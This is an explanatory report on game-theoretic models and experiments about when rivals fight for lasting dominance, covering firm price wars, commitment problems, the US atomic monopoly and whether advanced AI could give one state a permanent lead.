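If the survivor of a price war could earn two-thirds of the joint profit, a patient firm would expect more than half of that profit from fighting only if its chance of winning exceeded 75 per cent. Wiseman calculates how much financial strength must vary to produce such chances in a market where larger output raises each firm's costs. When a price war weakens both firms' finances equally fast, three levels of strength above bankruptcy are enough to rule out collusion. When the attacker's finances deteriorate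 ten times as fast as its rival's, 15 levels are needed. The high cost of attacking therefore does not guarantee peace if one firm can become much stronger than the other.

Trade can matter for a similar reason. In a two-period model of conflict, letting rivals trade goods reverses some of the effects of patience.

Peace may also last if relative strength never changes, even if the division between rivals is very unequal. Suppose one firm would always have a 70 per cent chance of winning a price war and the other 30 per cent. A 70–30 division gives each firm what it could expect from fighting, and neither will later have reason to demand more.

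When strength varies, firms that are not perfectly patient can sometimes sustain collusion by dividing profits according to strength. In one of Wiseman's examples, equal sharing fails but collusion survives if the stronger firm gets 90 per cent of the profit. A binding commitment to future prices would also prevent a price war, because it would make a weak firm's promises credible.

Sometimes a rival cannot be eliminated. In the 1880s, American courts relieved bankrupt railways of most of their fixed costs and told them to cut prices to win business, so a railway could not expect to eliminate a competitor by bankrupting it. The ordinary theory of repeated games therefore applied. A state whose rival could always rebuild, or retaliate after a defeat, would be in a similar position.

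Finally, conflict may be so destructive that winning isn't worth it, but only if the damage lasts. In the model by McBride and Skaperdas, with the same arming costs as before, a war that destroyed one period's entire prize would raise the level of patience above which rivals fight only from one third to 0.625. More patient rivals would still fight, because the prize returns in full the next period. If war instead destroyed more than 60 per cent of every period's prize from then on, peace would be worth more than war at any level of patience, because the damage would exceed the 60 points a period that two armed rivals spend on weapons.

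### How far do these rivals resemble states under a treaty?

Wiseman argues that the model of firms applies naturally to countries whose military strength varies. *War and Stability in Dynamic International Systems* (Krainin and Wiseman, 2016) develops this into a bargaining model of war with any number of countries. The political scientist Robert Powell had linked war to rapid shifts in power, but Wiseman's result suggests that the prospect of large shifts can cause war even if the shifts are gradual.

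A decisive strategic advantage would remove some of the exceptions above. By definition, its holder could stop defeated rivals from recovering and new ones from emerging. Relative strength is also unlikely to stay constant while states develop a powerful new technology. Two of the other exceptions might still apply, because war might do lasting damage and states might gain more from living alongside independent rivals than from ruling them.

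The greatest difference is in how much the rivals spend on weapons during peace. In the armed peace described earlier, each side gets only 20 points a period after paying for weapons, while permanent victory brings 100. A very patient side therefore does better by fighting if its chance of winning is above 20 per cent, and equal rivals each have a 50 per cent chance. If the damage from war stayed the same, a treaty that cut each side's arms spending from 30 points to 5 would raise the discount factor above which war is the better choice from one third to 0.75. Cutting spending to 1 point would raise it to about 0.94.

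Disarmament may also make cheating more likely to succeed. If a treaty disarms both sides completely, peace is worth more to each, at 50 points a period, and the break-even chance rises to 50 per cent. But in the model by Caro-Burnett and colleagues, a country that arms alone against a disarmed rival is certain to win. Whether disarmament is safer than an armed peace depends on how much a state can build before its rival responds, and on what the rival has kept in reserve.

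Caro-Burnett and colleagues find that when full disarmament would fail, the countries can sometimes avoid war by arming more heavily in the periods when one could eliminate the other. Even so, permanent cooperation becomes impossible as the discount factor δ approaches 1, meaning that the countries value future payoffs almost as much as present ones.

Treaty rivals also have less information than the rivals in these models. Firms in Wiseman's main model can see one another's strength and past choices, and the countries studied by Caro-Burnett and colleagues see each other's arms before they decide whether to fight. But a government bound by a treaty might hide a forbidden project until it was close to success. The models predict conflict even without secret cheating, though they cannot show how much inspections would help, since there is nothing for an inspector to discover.

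Defeat may be worse for a state than for a firm, because a bankrupt company's shareholders can usually lose no more than they invested, whereas a conquered people may lose their freedom or their lives. In the calculations for McBride and Skaperdas's model, an eliminated side gets zero points a period. If it instead lost more than 60 points in every later period, a patient side with an even chance of winning would prefer the armed peace, worth 20 points a period. States that greatly fear defeat would therefore be less willing to risk open war than these models suggest.

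That fear restrains a state only if its own bid for dominance exposes it to defeat. A state would have less reason to hold back if it expected to survive a failed bid, or thought its rival was about to try. McBride and Skaperdas assume that losing a war always means elimination, but a failed secret bid might only return the rivals to open competition.

McBride and Skaperdas offer suggestive historical evidence. They argue that hopes of lasting dominance help explain why the First World War continued after trench warfare had produced a stalemate with heavy losses and neither side could have much doubt about the other's strength. They also point to the Allies' determination in the Second World War to prevent Germany from recovering as it had after the First. But both examples concern governments already at war, so they are weaker evidence about whether a government at peace would risk a working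 agreement for the chance of permanent victory.

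## How do people and AI models behave in experiments on this problem?

Laboratory experiments that vary only the expected length of a game have found that people cooperate more when they expect a longer future, as long as neither player can win permanently. When the winner of a fight keeps everything afterwards, a longer expected future makes people more likely to fight.

Researchers end the game at random. After each round, a die roll or a computer determines whether the same two players continue. The chance of another round, called the continuation probability, serves as the discount factor δ. The game lasts two rounds on average when this probability is 0.5, and four when it is 0.75.

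### Cooperation in ordinary repeated dilemmas

In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó (2005) had 390 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles play prisoner's dilemmas for money. After a few practice games, they cooperated 9 per cent of the time in games with a single round, 27 per cent when each round had a 50 per cent chance of being followed by another, and 38 per cent when that chance was 75 per cent.

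Dal Bó also ran games with a known length of one, two or four rounds, to check whether longer games encourage cooperation even when players give no thought to future punishment. Players cooperated 11 per cent of the time in the last round of the four-round games, compared with 35 per cent in the fourth round of games that had a 75 per cent chance of continuing.

The payoffs also affected cooperation. Dal Bó used two versions of the dilemma, for which the threshold (T − R)/(T − P) is about 0.54 and 0.45. At a continuation probability of 0.5, steady cooperation is therefore an equilibrium only in the second version, where both players cooperated in 19 per cent of rounds, compared with 3 per cent in the first.

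Even at 0.75, where cooperation was an equilibrium in both versions, players defected more often than they cooperated. Mistrust is one possible reason. *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2026) removed it by pairing people with a computer and telling them it followed the grim trigger. With the paper's payoffs, cooperating was the better choice above a continuation probability of 0.5. Among students, first-round cooperation rose from 10 per cent at 0.1 to 76 per cent at 0.7.

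However, only 1 to 3 per cent of subjects made the best choice in every round. Many started by cooperating and then defected when they guessed the game was about to end. This was a mistake because the chance of another round never changed, yet subjects did it more often as they gained experience.

### A coin toss for the whole future

McBride and Skaperdas tested their model of war and armed peace on 72 UCLA students, using the same three continuation probabilities as Dal Bó. Each pair had 100 points to divide in every round. If both players chose "split", each got 50 points and paid a fee of 30, which represented spending on arms. If either chose "flip", a coin toss picked a winner. After costs, the winner gained 40 points in that round and the loser lost 30. In every later round, the winner got all 100 points and the loser got nothing.

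The players chose once, at the start, and their choice applied to all later rounds. On average, flipping paid less than splitting in a single-round game, but more when the probability of continuing to another round was 0.5 or 0.75. Players flipped in 27 per cent of choices when that probability was 0, 63 per cent when it was 0.5 and 66 per cent when it was 0.75.

The table compares these results with Dal Bó's. The payoffs differed, so only the direction of change is comparable.

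| Continuation probability | Ordinary dilemma: cooperative choices | Ordinary dilemma: both cooperate | Lasting victory: choices to split | Lasting victory: both split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 1% | 73% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 14% | 37% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 38% | 24% | 34% | 8% |

One player alone could force the coin toss, so peace was much less common than individual choices to split. At 0.5, players chose to split more than a third of the time, but both players did so in only about one match in eight.

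Nearly all of the change came between 0 and 0.5. Between 0.5 and 0.75, flips rose only from 63 to 66 per cent, which could easily be due to chance. They rose from 51 to 73 per cent in the session that began with single rounds and moved on to longer games, but hardly changed in the other two sessions. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the possibility of future rounds encouraged conflict, but weaker evidence that conflict keeps rising as games are expected to last longer.

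Flipping also wasn't a betrayal, because it gave both players the same chance of winning and broke no promise. The students showed that they would gamble on a lasting victory, but their choices don't show whether they would cheat a partner who trusted them.

### Bargaining before a shift in power

A side that expects to become weaker has a different motive for conflict. In *The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley, 2011), player A offered player B a share of a prize worth 1 in each round. If B refused, both paid 0.2 and a lottery gave one of them the whole prize in that round and every later one. B had a 70 per cent chance of winning the lottery in the first round, but only 30 per cent from the second round on.

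If the continuation probability is 0.7, fighting at once is worth about 2.1 to B on average. Accepting is worth at most 1.6, even if A offers the entire first prize, because A will have no reason to offer more than 0.24 in later rounds. A would gain by promising B better terms, but nothing would make A keep the promise. If the continuation probability is 0.3, fighting is worth only 0.8 to B, and A can prevent it by offering 0.73 in the first round.

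Tingley ran the game with 36 students at each continuation probability. They played a series of opponents and then repeated the series. The table shows how often B refused the first offer in the second series.

| Size of first offer | Continuation probability 0.3 | Continuation probability 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 51% | 63% |
| At least 0.5 | 45% | 61% |
| At least 0.7 | 35% | 61% |

The evidence is weak when offers of all sizes are counted together. A gap as large as the one between 51 and 63 per cent would arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time, and the figures over both series, 53 and 58 per cent, are not clearly different. The effect is much stronger for generous offers. Players usually refused stingy offers whatever the continuation probability, so those offers provide little evidence about the future's influence.

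The theory also predicted that B would never refuse at 0.3, but B often did, partly because A offered too little. The average offer in the second series was 0.63, below the 0.73 needed to keep the peace.

Quek (2015), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, varied whether a promise was binding and kept the shift in power the same. Two countries bargained over 10 points in two stages. They began as equals, but in the second stage country A could win 70 per cent of the prize by fighting. The computer held A to its first-stage demand in one condition, while A could change it in the other.

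If war costs each side 2 points, B gets 3 points by fighting at once. When A's demand is binding, A can avoid a war by leaving B those 3 points. When the demand isn't binding, A can later leave B with only 1 point, so B should fight while the two sides are still equal. Quek found that the lack of a binding promise sharply increased conflict. When power was shifting, hiding each side's cost of war from the other made no significant difference.

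A computer enforced the promises in this experiment, and states have no equivalent. But the result suggests that a shift in power is less dangerous when something prevents the stronger side from exploiting it.

An arms-race experiment by Abbink and colleagues (2019) came closer to modelling a decisive strategic advantage. In each round, players could buy weapons, and the better-armed player could pay to strike. A strike almost wiped out the victim's ability to earn and ended its ability to strike back. A balance of power helped keep the peace. Trade that benefited both players reduced the risk of confrontation but did not always prevent a costly arms race.

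More surprisingly, deterrence was stronger when players could not see each other's weapons, possibly because neither could be sure of being better armed. If so, inspections that reveal the size of each side's arsenal could weaken deterrence by showing the stronger side that it can safely attack.

### Stakes, students and imposed rules

These experiments are useful because researchers can assign the cause they want to study. For instance, Reed, Clark and colleagues (2016) randomly placed subjects in bargaining situations that create a commitment problem (*Bargaining in the shadow of a commitment problem*). Nobody can do this with states, and in historical cases, governments that expect a long rivalry also differ from others in many ways that affect whether they fight.

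The stakes were tiny, though. A student who lost one of McBride and Skaperdas's coin tosses paid 30 points, worth 75 cents at most. Each student also played 12 or 24 matches, so good and bad luck tended to even out. A state trying to gain permanent dominance might get only one attempt and could lose everything, so it may be more cautious than the students were.

In the supplement to *Rationalist Experiments on War*, by contrast, Quek suggests that people may trust a rival less when lives depend on it. If so, an experiment played for a few dollars understates how much conflict the commitment problem causes. High stakes might both reduce the temptation to gamble for dominance and increase the fear of being dominated, which makes it hard to infer from the laboratory how often states would fight.

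The use of students may matter less. When Duffy and colleagues repeated their experiment with online workers, cooperation also rose with the continuation probability, from 26 per cent at 0.1 to 74 per cent at 0.7. Tingley sees no clear reason why political or military leaders would respond to a longer future in the opposite way, though he notes they might have more experience with shifting power and so follow the theory more closely.

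Some evidence for this comes from how subjects learned. In Dal Bó's single-round games, cooperation fell from 26 per cent in the first match to 5 per cent in the last, while players with a continuation probability of 0.75 learned to cooperate. In Tingley's experiment, a longer future had a larger effect in the second series than in the first. Understanding the game had a similar effect in McBride and Skaperdas's study. Afterwards, 52 of the 72 students said they had flipped more as the future grew longer and explained why. Two-thirds of them had behaved as the theory predicted, compared with a fifth of the others. If governments reason more carefully than students, they may cooperate more in an ordinary rivalry and fight more when victory would last.

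The rules are a bigger obstacle to applying these results to states. McBride and Skaperdas's rules barred the losers of the coin toss from fighting again. The students' behaviour therefore shows how people act when they know a victory will be permanent, but not whether a real victory would be.

The experimenters also fixed the chance of winning at 50 per cent. With their payoffs, a player who cares only about average earnings should gamble if the chance of winning is above 71 per cent in a single round, 41 per cent at a continuation probability of 0.5, or 30 per cent at 0.75. A government that saw a 5 per cent chance of winning dominance by cheating would be well below all three thresholds, and the students never faced odds that low. They also had nothing like a disarmament treaty to lose, because they kept paying for arms in every round of peace.

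### Language models and the length of the game

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, also respond to the length of a repeated dilemma, but not all in the same way. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered models from Google and OpenAI in tournaments against programmed strategies such as tit for tat and the grim trigger. The payoffs were the standard 5, 3, 1 and 0. Before each move, a model received the rules, the match history and the chance that the match would end after that round. It then had to explain its choice.

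The table shows how often the newer model from each company cooperated.

| Chance that the match ends after each round | Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash | OpenAI's GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

These chances correspond to discount factors of 0.9, 0.75 and 0.25, and the threshold for cooperation with these payoffs is 0.5. Gemini mostly cooperated above the threshold and almost always defected below it, which fits the theory well. GPT-4o mini became slightly more cooperative below the threshold, contrary to the theory.

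The tournaments also had a form of natural selection. After each of the first four phases, high-scoring strategies gained copies and the others lost them. Each model began with 2 of the 24 places. When matches had a 75 per cent chance of ending after each round, GPT-4o mini had disappeared by the third phase, and Gemini finished with 16 places.

The difference may come partly from how the models reasoned about the time horizon. In a sample of explanations from the shortest matches, Gemini mentioned the horizon in 146 of 148, and GPT-4o mini in 3 of 10. When matches had a 25 per cent chance of ending, Gemini cooperated in 63 per cent of the moves for which it mentioned the horizon and 82 per cent of those for which it didn't. This is consistent with Payne and Alloui-Cros's view that the reasoning affected the choice, though a model's explanation may not show what caused its move.

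Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and both models were small and far less capable than the best ones now available. The results are therefore a poor guide to what a current model would do, and the contrast between the two companies' models may not have lasted. But the results do show that two models given the same instructions can respond to a shorter future in opposite ways, so a government that relied on one for strategic advice could not assume it would follow the theory.

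The tournaments did not test how players behave when they could win permanently. A strategy could die out between phases, but no move in a match could eliminate the opponent or stop it from retaliating in the next round. Gemini defected in response to matches that were likely to end soon, whereas a bid for dominance is most tempting when a player expects a long future.

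## What do states do when a rival may gain a commanding lead?

A state that sees a rival pulling ahead can try to catch up, negotiate limits, accept a weaker position, or attack while it still has a good chance of winning. An attack meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger is called a preventive attack, and in theory even a well-informed government could have good reason to launch one. But the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its monopoly on the atomic bomb, which lasted from 1945 to 1949.

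### Why a declining state may attack

War destroys lives and wealth, so there is normally some division of the disputed territory or resources that both sides would prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gave two main reasons why rational governments might fight anyway. Each may bluff about its strength or resolve to get a better deal, which can lead the other to misjudge what it will accept. Or they may face a commitment problem, which can cause war even when neither side has secrets.

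Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 point in every period. With a discount factor of 0.9, getting the whole prize forever is worth 10 points today. If they fought a war, the winner would get the whole prize forever, and each side would lose 1 point from the fighting. The declining state would have a 0.7 chance of winning if it fought now, but only 0.3 if it fought in any later period.

If it fights now, it can expect

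0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 points.

If it waits, war will be worth only 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2 points to it in the next period. The rising state will then need to offer it just 0.2 points a period to avoid a fight. Even if the declining state gets the entire prize in the first period, waiting is worth at most

1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 points.

So the declining state attacks, although both sides could do better. War gives the rising state 2 points on average, while a permanent division of 0.65 to 0.35 would be worth 6.5 points to the declining state and 3.5 to the rising one. The rising state would promise this division today, but both sides know that one period later it could cut the declining state's share to 0.2 without provoking a war.

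If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 0.68, waiting could be worth 1 + 0.9 × 5.8, or about 6.2 points, and peace would hold. A more gradual fall from 0.7 to 0.3, in ten equal steps, would also allow peace, because the rising state could compensate its rival in each period, starting with 96 per cent of the first period's prize.

These figures assume that the rising state makes all the offers and later concedes as little as it can. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives a more general condition. The most a rising state can credibly promise its rival is what remains after the rising state gets as much as it could by fighting. If that is worth less to the rival than war today, no form of bargaining can keep the peace. The table applies both assumptions to the example, in which war now is worth 6 points to the declining state.

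| Declining state's later chance of winning | Most it can get by waiting, if the rival later concedes the minimum | Most it can get by waiting, if the rival later concedes all it credibly can |
|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | 6.2 | 8.0 |
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 6.4 |
| 0.3 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

When the chance falls to 0.5, peace depends on how generous the stronger side will be, and at 0.3 generosity isn't enough. The last row represents a rival about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, which gives the strongest reason to attack. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops superintelligence.

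Patience makes a declining state more likely to attack if the damage from war is temporary. In Fearon's model, war does damage only once, so a sufficiently patient state would attack to prevent almost any lasting decline. Powell assumes instead that war destroys a share of the prize in every later period. If that share is one fifth, even a very patient state attacks only if its chance of winning would otherwise fall by more than 25 percentage points.

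A rising state can sometimes prevent an attack by giving up part of its new strength. Fearon suggests that this explains a custom of European diplomacy, in which states that gained territory were expected to let others make compensating gains.

### When striking first is an advantage

A state may also attack because whoever strikes first is more likely to win. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. He argues that no amount of repetition can make them cooperate, because the victim of a betrayal may not survive to retaliate.

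That conclusion depends on how likely the attempt is to succeed and how much the state making it would lose. Suppose two equal states are dividing a prize worth 1 point, and each would lose 0.1 points by fighting a war. If the state that attacks first wins 65 per cent of the time, each state needs a share of at least 0.55 to refrain from attacking. Together they need 1.1 points, so no division can satisfy both. If the attacker wins only 55 per cent of the time, each needs 0.45 and peace is possible.

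Powell shows that a first-strike advantage is another case of a sudden shift in power. A state that decides to keep negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first, which immediately worsens its own prospects.

Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often makes every peaceful settlement impossible. European leaders in 1914 apparently thought attacking first was a great advantage, yet they had been living at peace with the same weapons. He thinks such advantages more often leave less room for compromise, which makes other disputes and misjudgements more dangerous. He also doubts that two states would fight if each wanted to attack only when it expected the other to do so, since they could talk. In Chassang and Padró i Miquel's later model, however, small uncertainties about the other side's payoffs can be enough to break the peace.

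Fear of decline influenced Germany in 1914. Its leaders worried that Russia was growing stronger and would later press harder in the Balkans, where it could threaten the stability of Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. Russia might have preferred to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise once Russia was stronger. But German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. Fearon concludes that preventive motives made them more willing to risk war but did not cause the war on their own.

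### A long future can delay agreement

If a shift in power would make both sides worse off, they have reason to negotiate limits before it happens. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, divides this task into two stages, bargaining over which agreement to adopt and then enforcing it.

In the enforcement stage, a state gets z points a year from the agreement. If it cheats, it gets a points a year until the other side detects the cheating and responds, which takes Δ years. This delay is the detection lag. After that, cooperation ends for good and the cheat loses c points a year. If r is the annual discount rate, which is lower for more patient states, keeping the agreement pays when

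rΔ ≤ ln[(a + c)/(a − z)].

Suppose each state gains 2 points a year while its cheating goes undetected, loses 1 a year after cooperation breaks down, and gets 0.5 a year from the agreement. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the agreement can last if cheating is detected within 6.9 years. If one state gets only 0.2 points a year from the agreement, the limit drops to 5.1 years, because that state has less to lose.

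Patience therefore helps enforce agreements, as long as cheating leads to punishment. Fearon notes an exception in civil wars, where a faction that gains control of the state may be able to eliminate or permanently weaken its opponents with a single betrayal, so they cannot retaliate.

But patience makes bargaining harder. If two states expect an agreement to last, each has more reason to hold out for better terms. Fearon models this as a war of attrition, in which both sides suffer losses until one gives way. Suppose the better of two deals is worth 1 point a year to a state, the worse deal is worth nothing, and each state loses 5 points a year while there is no agreement. In the equilibrium with the longest delay, the states take one year on average to agree at a discount rate of 10 per cent, and ten years at 1 per cent. They agree sooner in other equilibria, and may agree without delay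 if they can offer compromises.

The early Cold War fits this account fairly well. In 1955, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. He was willing to bear the costs of an arms race because he expected the Soviet Union to give way first.

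When the two sides did reach agreements, they chose terms they could check. In 1963 they banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which each could detect, and satellites later let them monitor limits on missiles. Governments have little reason to negotiate seriously over agreements they expect to be unenforceable, so good compliance with existing treaties is weak evidence that states would keep a treaty when breaking it might bring them permanent dominance.

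### How strong was the American monopoly?

The United States used two atomic bombs against Japan in August 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949. The table compares official American stockpile figures, released by the Department of Energy (1993), with the higher estimates in Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*. A megaton is the explosive power of a million tons of TNT.

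| Year | Weapons, official figure | Total power in megatons, official figure | Weapons, Gartner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |

By either count, the United States had few bombs for most of its nuclear monopoly. The stockpile then grew quickly and peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013).

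American planners did not expect early atomic weapons to win a world war. Holloway recounts in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded in May 1949 that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The war plan approved that December assumed that Soviet forces would overrun much of Western Europe. The Western allies would hold Britain and North Africa, continue bombing, and eventually return to the continent, much as they had in the Second World War. The limited Soviet evidence suggests that planners in Moscow expected a similar war.

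### Why the Baruch Plan failed

In 1946 the United States offered to give up its monopoly on atomic weapons. Under the Baruch Plan, which Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations, an international authority would control atomic energy everywhere and all atomic weapons would be destroyed. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first.

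Each side asked the other to take the first risk. The American proposal would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own programme while the United States was still armed. The Soviet proposal would have required the United States to disarm before it could be sure that nobody else was building a bomb.

Even full disarmament would have left the two sides unequal. The Office of Net Assessment's *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a Pentagon-commissioned report, points out that if the agreement had later collapsed, the United States would probably have won the race to rearm because it had built bombs before. According to *American Scientist*, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, complained that the plan was designed to give the United States "a veiled monopoly".

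Personal and political factors also contributed to the plan's failure. President Truman chose Baruch because he wanted someone Senate conservatives would trust, and Baruch's changes to an earlier American proposal made the plan easier for Molotov to reject. But a better negotiator might have failed too. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan, and he may also have feared what international managers would see or do inside a closed country.

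The United States also tried to buy up the world's known sources of uranium. This could not preserve its monopoly, because the Soviet Union had access to uranium at home and in Czechoslovakia.

### The case for preventive war, and why it lost

The philosopher Bertrand Russell made the best-known public argument for using the American nuclear monopoly while it lasted. He wanted the United States to threaten the Soviet Union with war before the Soviets had the bomb, and he was prepared to see the threat carried out. He thought a one-sided nuclear war would be terrible, but better than a later war in which both sides had nuclear weapons. His eventual aim was a world government that could prevent any such war.

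George Quester's *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000) also counts Winston Churchill, the mathematician John von Neumann and the air force general Curtis LeMay among those who favoured waging or threatening preventive war. Blackwell's review of the book, *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, summarises Quester's main conclusion as being that a liberal democracy could not start a war of mass destruction in cold blood. The United States had already destroyed Japanese cities, but most Americans believed Japan had started that war.

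Historians differ over how seriously officials considered striking first. The Office of Net Assessment report says that discussion never went very far. The military historian Gentile finds that the idea became widespread and influenced postwar planning, although leaders were often cryptic about it because it went against an American ideal. Marc Trachtenberg, in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89), also finds such thinking surprisingly common up to 1954. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly advocated a war to secure peace, and the government disowned his remarks. These findings are compatible, since an idea can be common among planners without coming close to becoming policy.

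There were practical objections as well as moral ones. The diplomat George Kennan argued that Stalin was more patient than Hitler and that the United States could contain Soviet expansion without a war. American intelligence also expected the monopoly to last several years longer than it did, so acting seemed less urgent.

The growth of the American stockpile was another reason to wait. In 1947, the United States had only 13 bombs and little striking power, but it still had time before its nuclear monopoly ended. By the time it had 170 bombs, the monopoly was over or about to end. In the model of preventive war, a state attacks because its chance of winning is about to fall, but for most of this period, American planners could expect theirs to improve for a while.

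Quester judged that a preventive war against the Soviet Union would have been far from a permanent solution to the problem of nuclear weapons. Bombing could destroy laboratories and cities, but the United States would probably have needed to occupy or inspect a vast country for decades to stop it from trying again to build them.

### How little the monopoly coerced

The United States gained few obvious concessions from its nuclear monopoly. Truman made no explicit nuclear threats against the Soviet Union. Holloway argues that Stalin became more cautious about starting a war but also less willing to compromise, because he feared that concessions would invite further pressure. At a meeting of foreign ministers in London in September 1945, the Soviet side took a hard line, although American officials had hoped that the bomb would make Stalin more flexible.

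The clearest attempt to exploit the bomb came in July 1948, after the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe to signal that the United States might use nuclear weapons to defend it, though these aircraft had not been modified to carry atomic bombs. The bomb didn't give Truman control over Soviet policy, but it may have helped deter an attack on Western Europe, and it made the United States more willing to promise to defend its allies.

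China had no nuclear weapons when it challenged the United States in the 1950s. *China versus the United States*, a chapter of *Tempting Fate* (2019), describes how Chinese troops entered the Korean War in October 1950, even though the American economy was more than four times as large as China's. Chinese leaders feared having American forces permanently on their border. China also shelled islands held by Taiwan, an American ally, in 1954 and 1958.

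This is weaker evidence than it appears, because China had a nuclear-armed ally. Chinese officials who opposed entering the Korean War feared an American atomic attack, and those in favour replied that the Soviet alliance would deter one. American studies also found few good targets for atomic bombs in Korea, and attacking bases in China could have widened the war.

### Did the United States give up a chance of lasting dominance?

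From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. The Soviet Union, a hostile dictatorship, was racing to build its own, yet the United States did not attack it. One encouraging reading is that if a government can show such restraint with a near-decisive weapon, a rival's lead need not end in war or conquest.

The other reading is that the weapon was never decisive, so the case is a weak test of the theory. This seems the better account of the monopoly itself. American planners expected a long war after the first atomic attacks, and victory alone would not have prevented a later Soviet programme. If the chance of lasting dominance was below the break-even level, the theory also predicts restraint.

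The years just after 1949 are in some ways a harder test. At the end of 1949 the Soviet Union had only enough plutonium for its third bomb, and its arsenal grew slowly. The American stockpile rose to 299 weapons in 1950 and 841 in 1952. The United States had far more striking power than during its monopoly and clear evidence that its lead would shrink, yet it did not launch a preventive war. Moral objections, the danger to Western Europe and the prospect of Soviet nuclear retaliation were all reasons not to attack, so it is hard to know how much each mattered.

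Even this restraint is limited evidence about rivals under a treaty. The United States developed the bomb during a world war, without breaking any agreement with the Soviet Union. It is also only one case, and the country had strong political objections to starting wars. Its behaviour shows that a state with a large lead does not always attack, but we can infer little from it about what a different government would do if it thought a secret bid could give it a permanent advantage.

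The Soviet response may be more informative. When the United States gained its lead, Stalin poured resources into catching up and became harder to bargain with. A state that expects to win by getting ahead must therefore consider how much its rival can do before the lead becomes permanent.

### When a nuclear programme provokes attack

The United States faced a similar choice when China was close to building a nuclear bomb. In July 1963 President Kennedy asked Averell Harriman, his negotiator in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. In 1964 a State Department study argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not greatly change the balance of power, and that a strike might miss some facilities and would probably only delay the programme.

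On 15 September 1964 President Johnson and his senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a nuclear bomb than have the United States attack alone and unprovoked. The expected shift in power was too small, and the likely benefit of an attack too temporary, to justify the risks. They left open acting with the Soviet Union, or striking China's nuclear sites if war broke out for other reasons. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

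In *Known Unknowns* (2014), the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro offer a general explanation of when such programmes lead to war. Fearon's example takes the shift in power as given, whereas Debs and Monteiro consider a state that can choose whether to build the weapons that would cause it. If its rival can see the programme and would attack to stop it, the state has no reason to start. War therefore requires both some uncertainty about whether the state is building weapons and a shift in power large enough to make an attack worthwhile.

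Using Fearon's numbers, suppose the stronger state gets 0.7 points a period in peace, worth 7 points in total, and could get 6 by attacking now. A secret weapons programme by its rival would cut the stronger state's later chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.3, making waiting worth only 2.5. If the stronger state could see the programme, it would attack, leaving the rival with 2 points on average. The rival could get 3 by remaining at peace, so it would not start the programme.

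If the stronger state can't see what its rival is doing, attacking becomes the better choice once it thinks the chance of a secret programme is above 22 per cent. At 25 per cent, assuming the suspicion was well calibrated, three out of four attacks would hit a state that had no secret programme. If the stronger state lost 3 points by going to war instead of 1, it would wait until its suspicion reached about 48 per cent. If the loss stayed at 1 point but the programme would give the rival total dominance, a suspicion of 16 per cent would be enough.

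The difficulty and consequences of an attack help explain why states have struck some nuclear programmes and left others alone. In 1981 Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in a single air raid, a much smaller undertaking than a war against the Soviet Union or China. Israel still faced political consequences, and even the United States voted to condemn the raid at the United Nations.

The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, which Debs and Monteiro use as their main example, shows the danger of uncertainty. Iraq no longer had a nuclear weapons programme, but it had obstructed inspectors for years and let them work properly only when an invasion seemed likely. The United States invaded before the inspectors had finished, though the Office of Net Assessment report argues that it could have kept up the threat while they confirmed that the weapons did not exist.

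## Could advanced AI give one side an advantage that lasts?

Advanced AI might give one side a lasting advantage, but a lead in AI would not be enough by itself. A state would have to turn better AI into economic or military power before its rivals caught up, and then stop them from recovering. In the earlier model, the first task determines q, the chance that a bid for dominance succeeds, and the second determines how long the winner keeps receiving the payoff W.

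The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, examines the first task in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). The paper assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, and considers what the United States or China could do with it. Its central judgement is that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. The AI would have to perform specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and attempts to turn it into power might sometimes fail.

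CNAS lists five ways AGI could shift the balance: economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI, and political effects. The last two could weaken the country that builds AGI.

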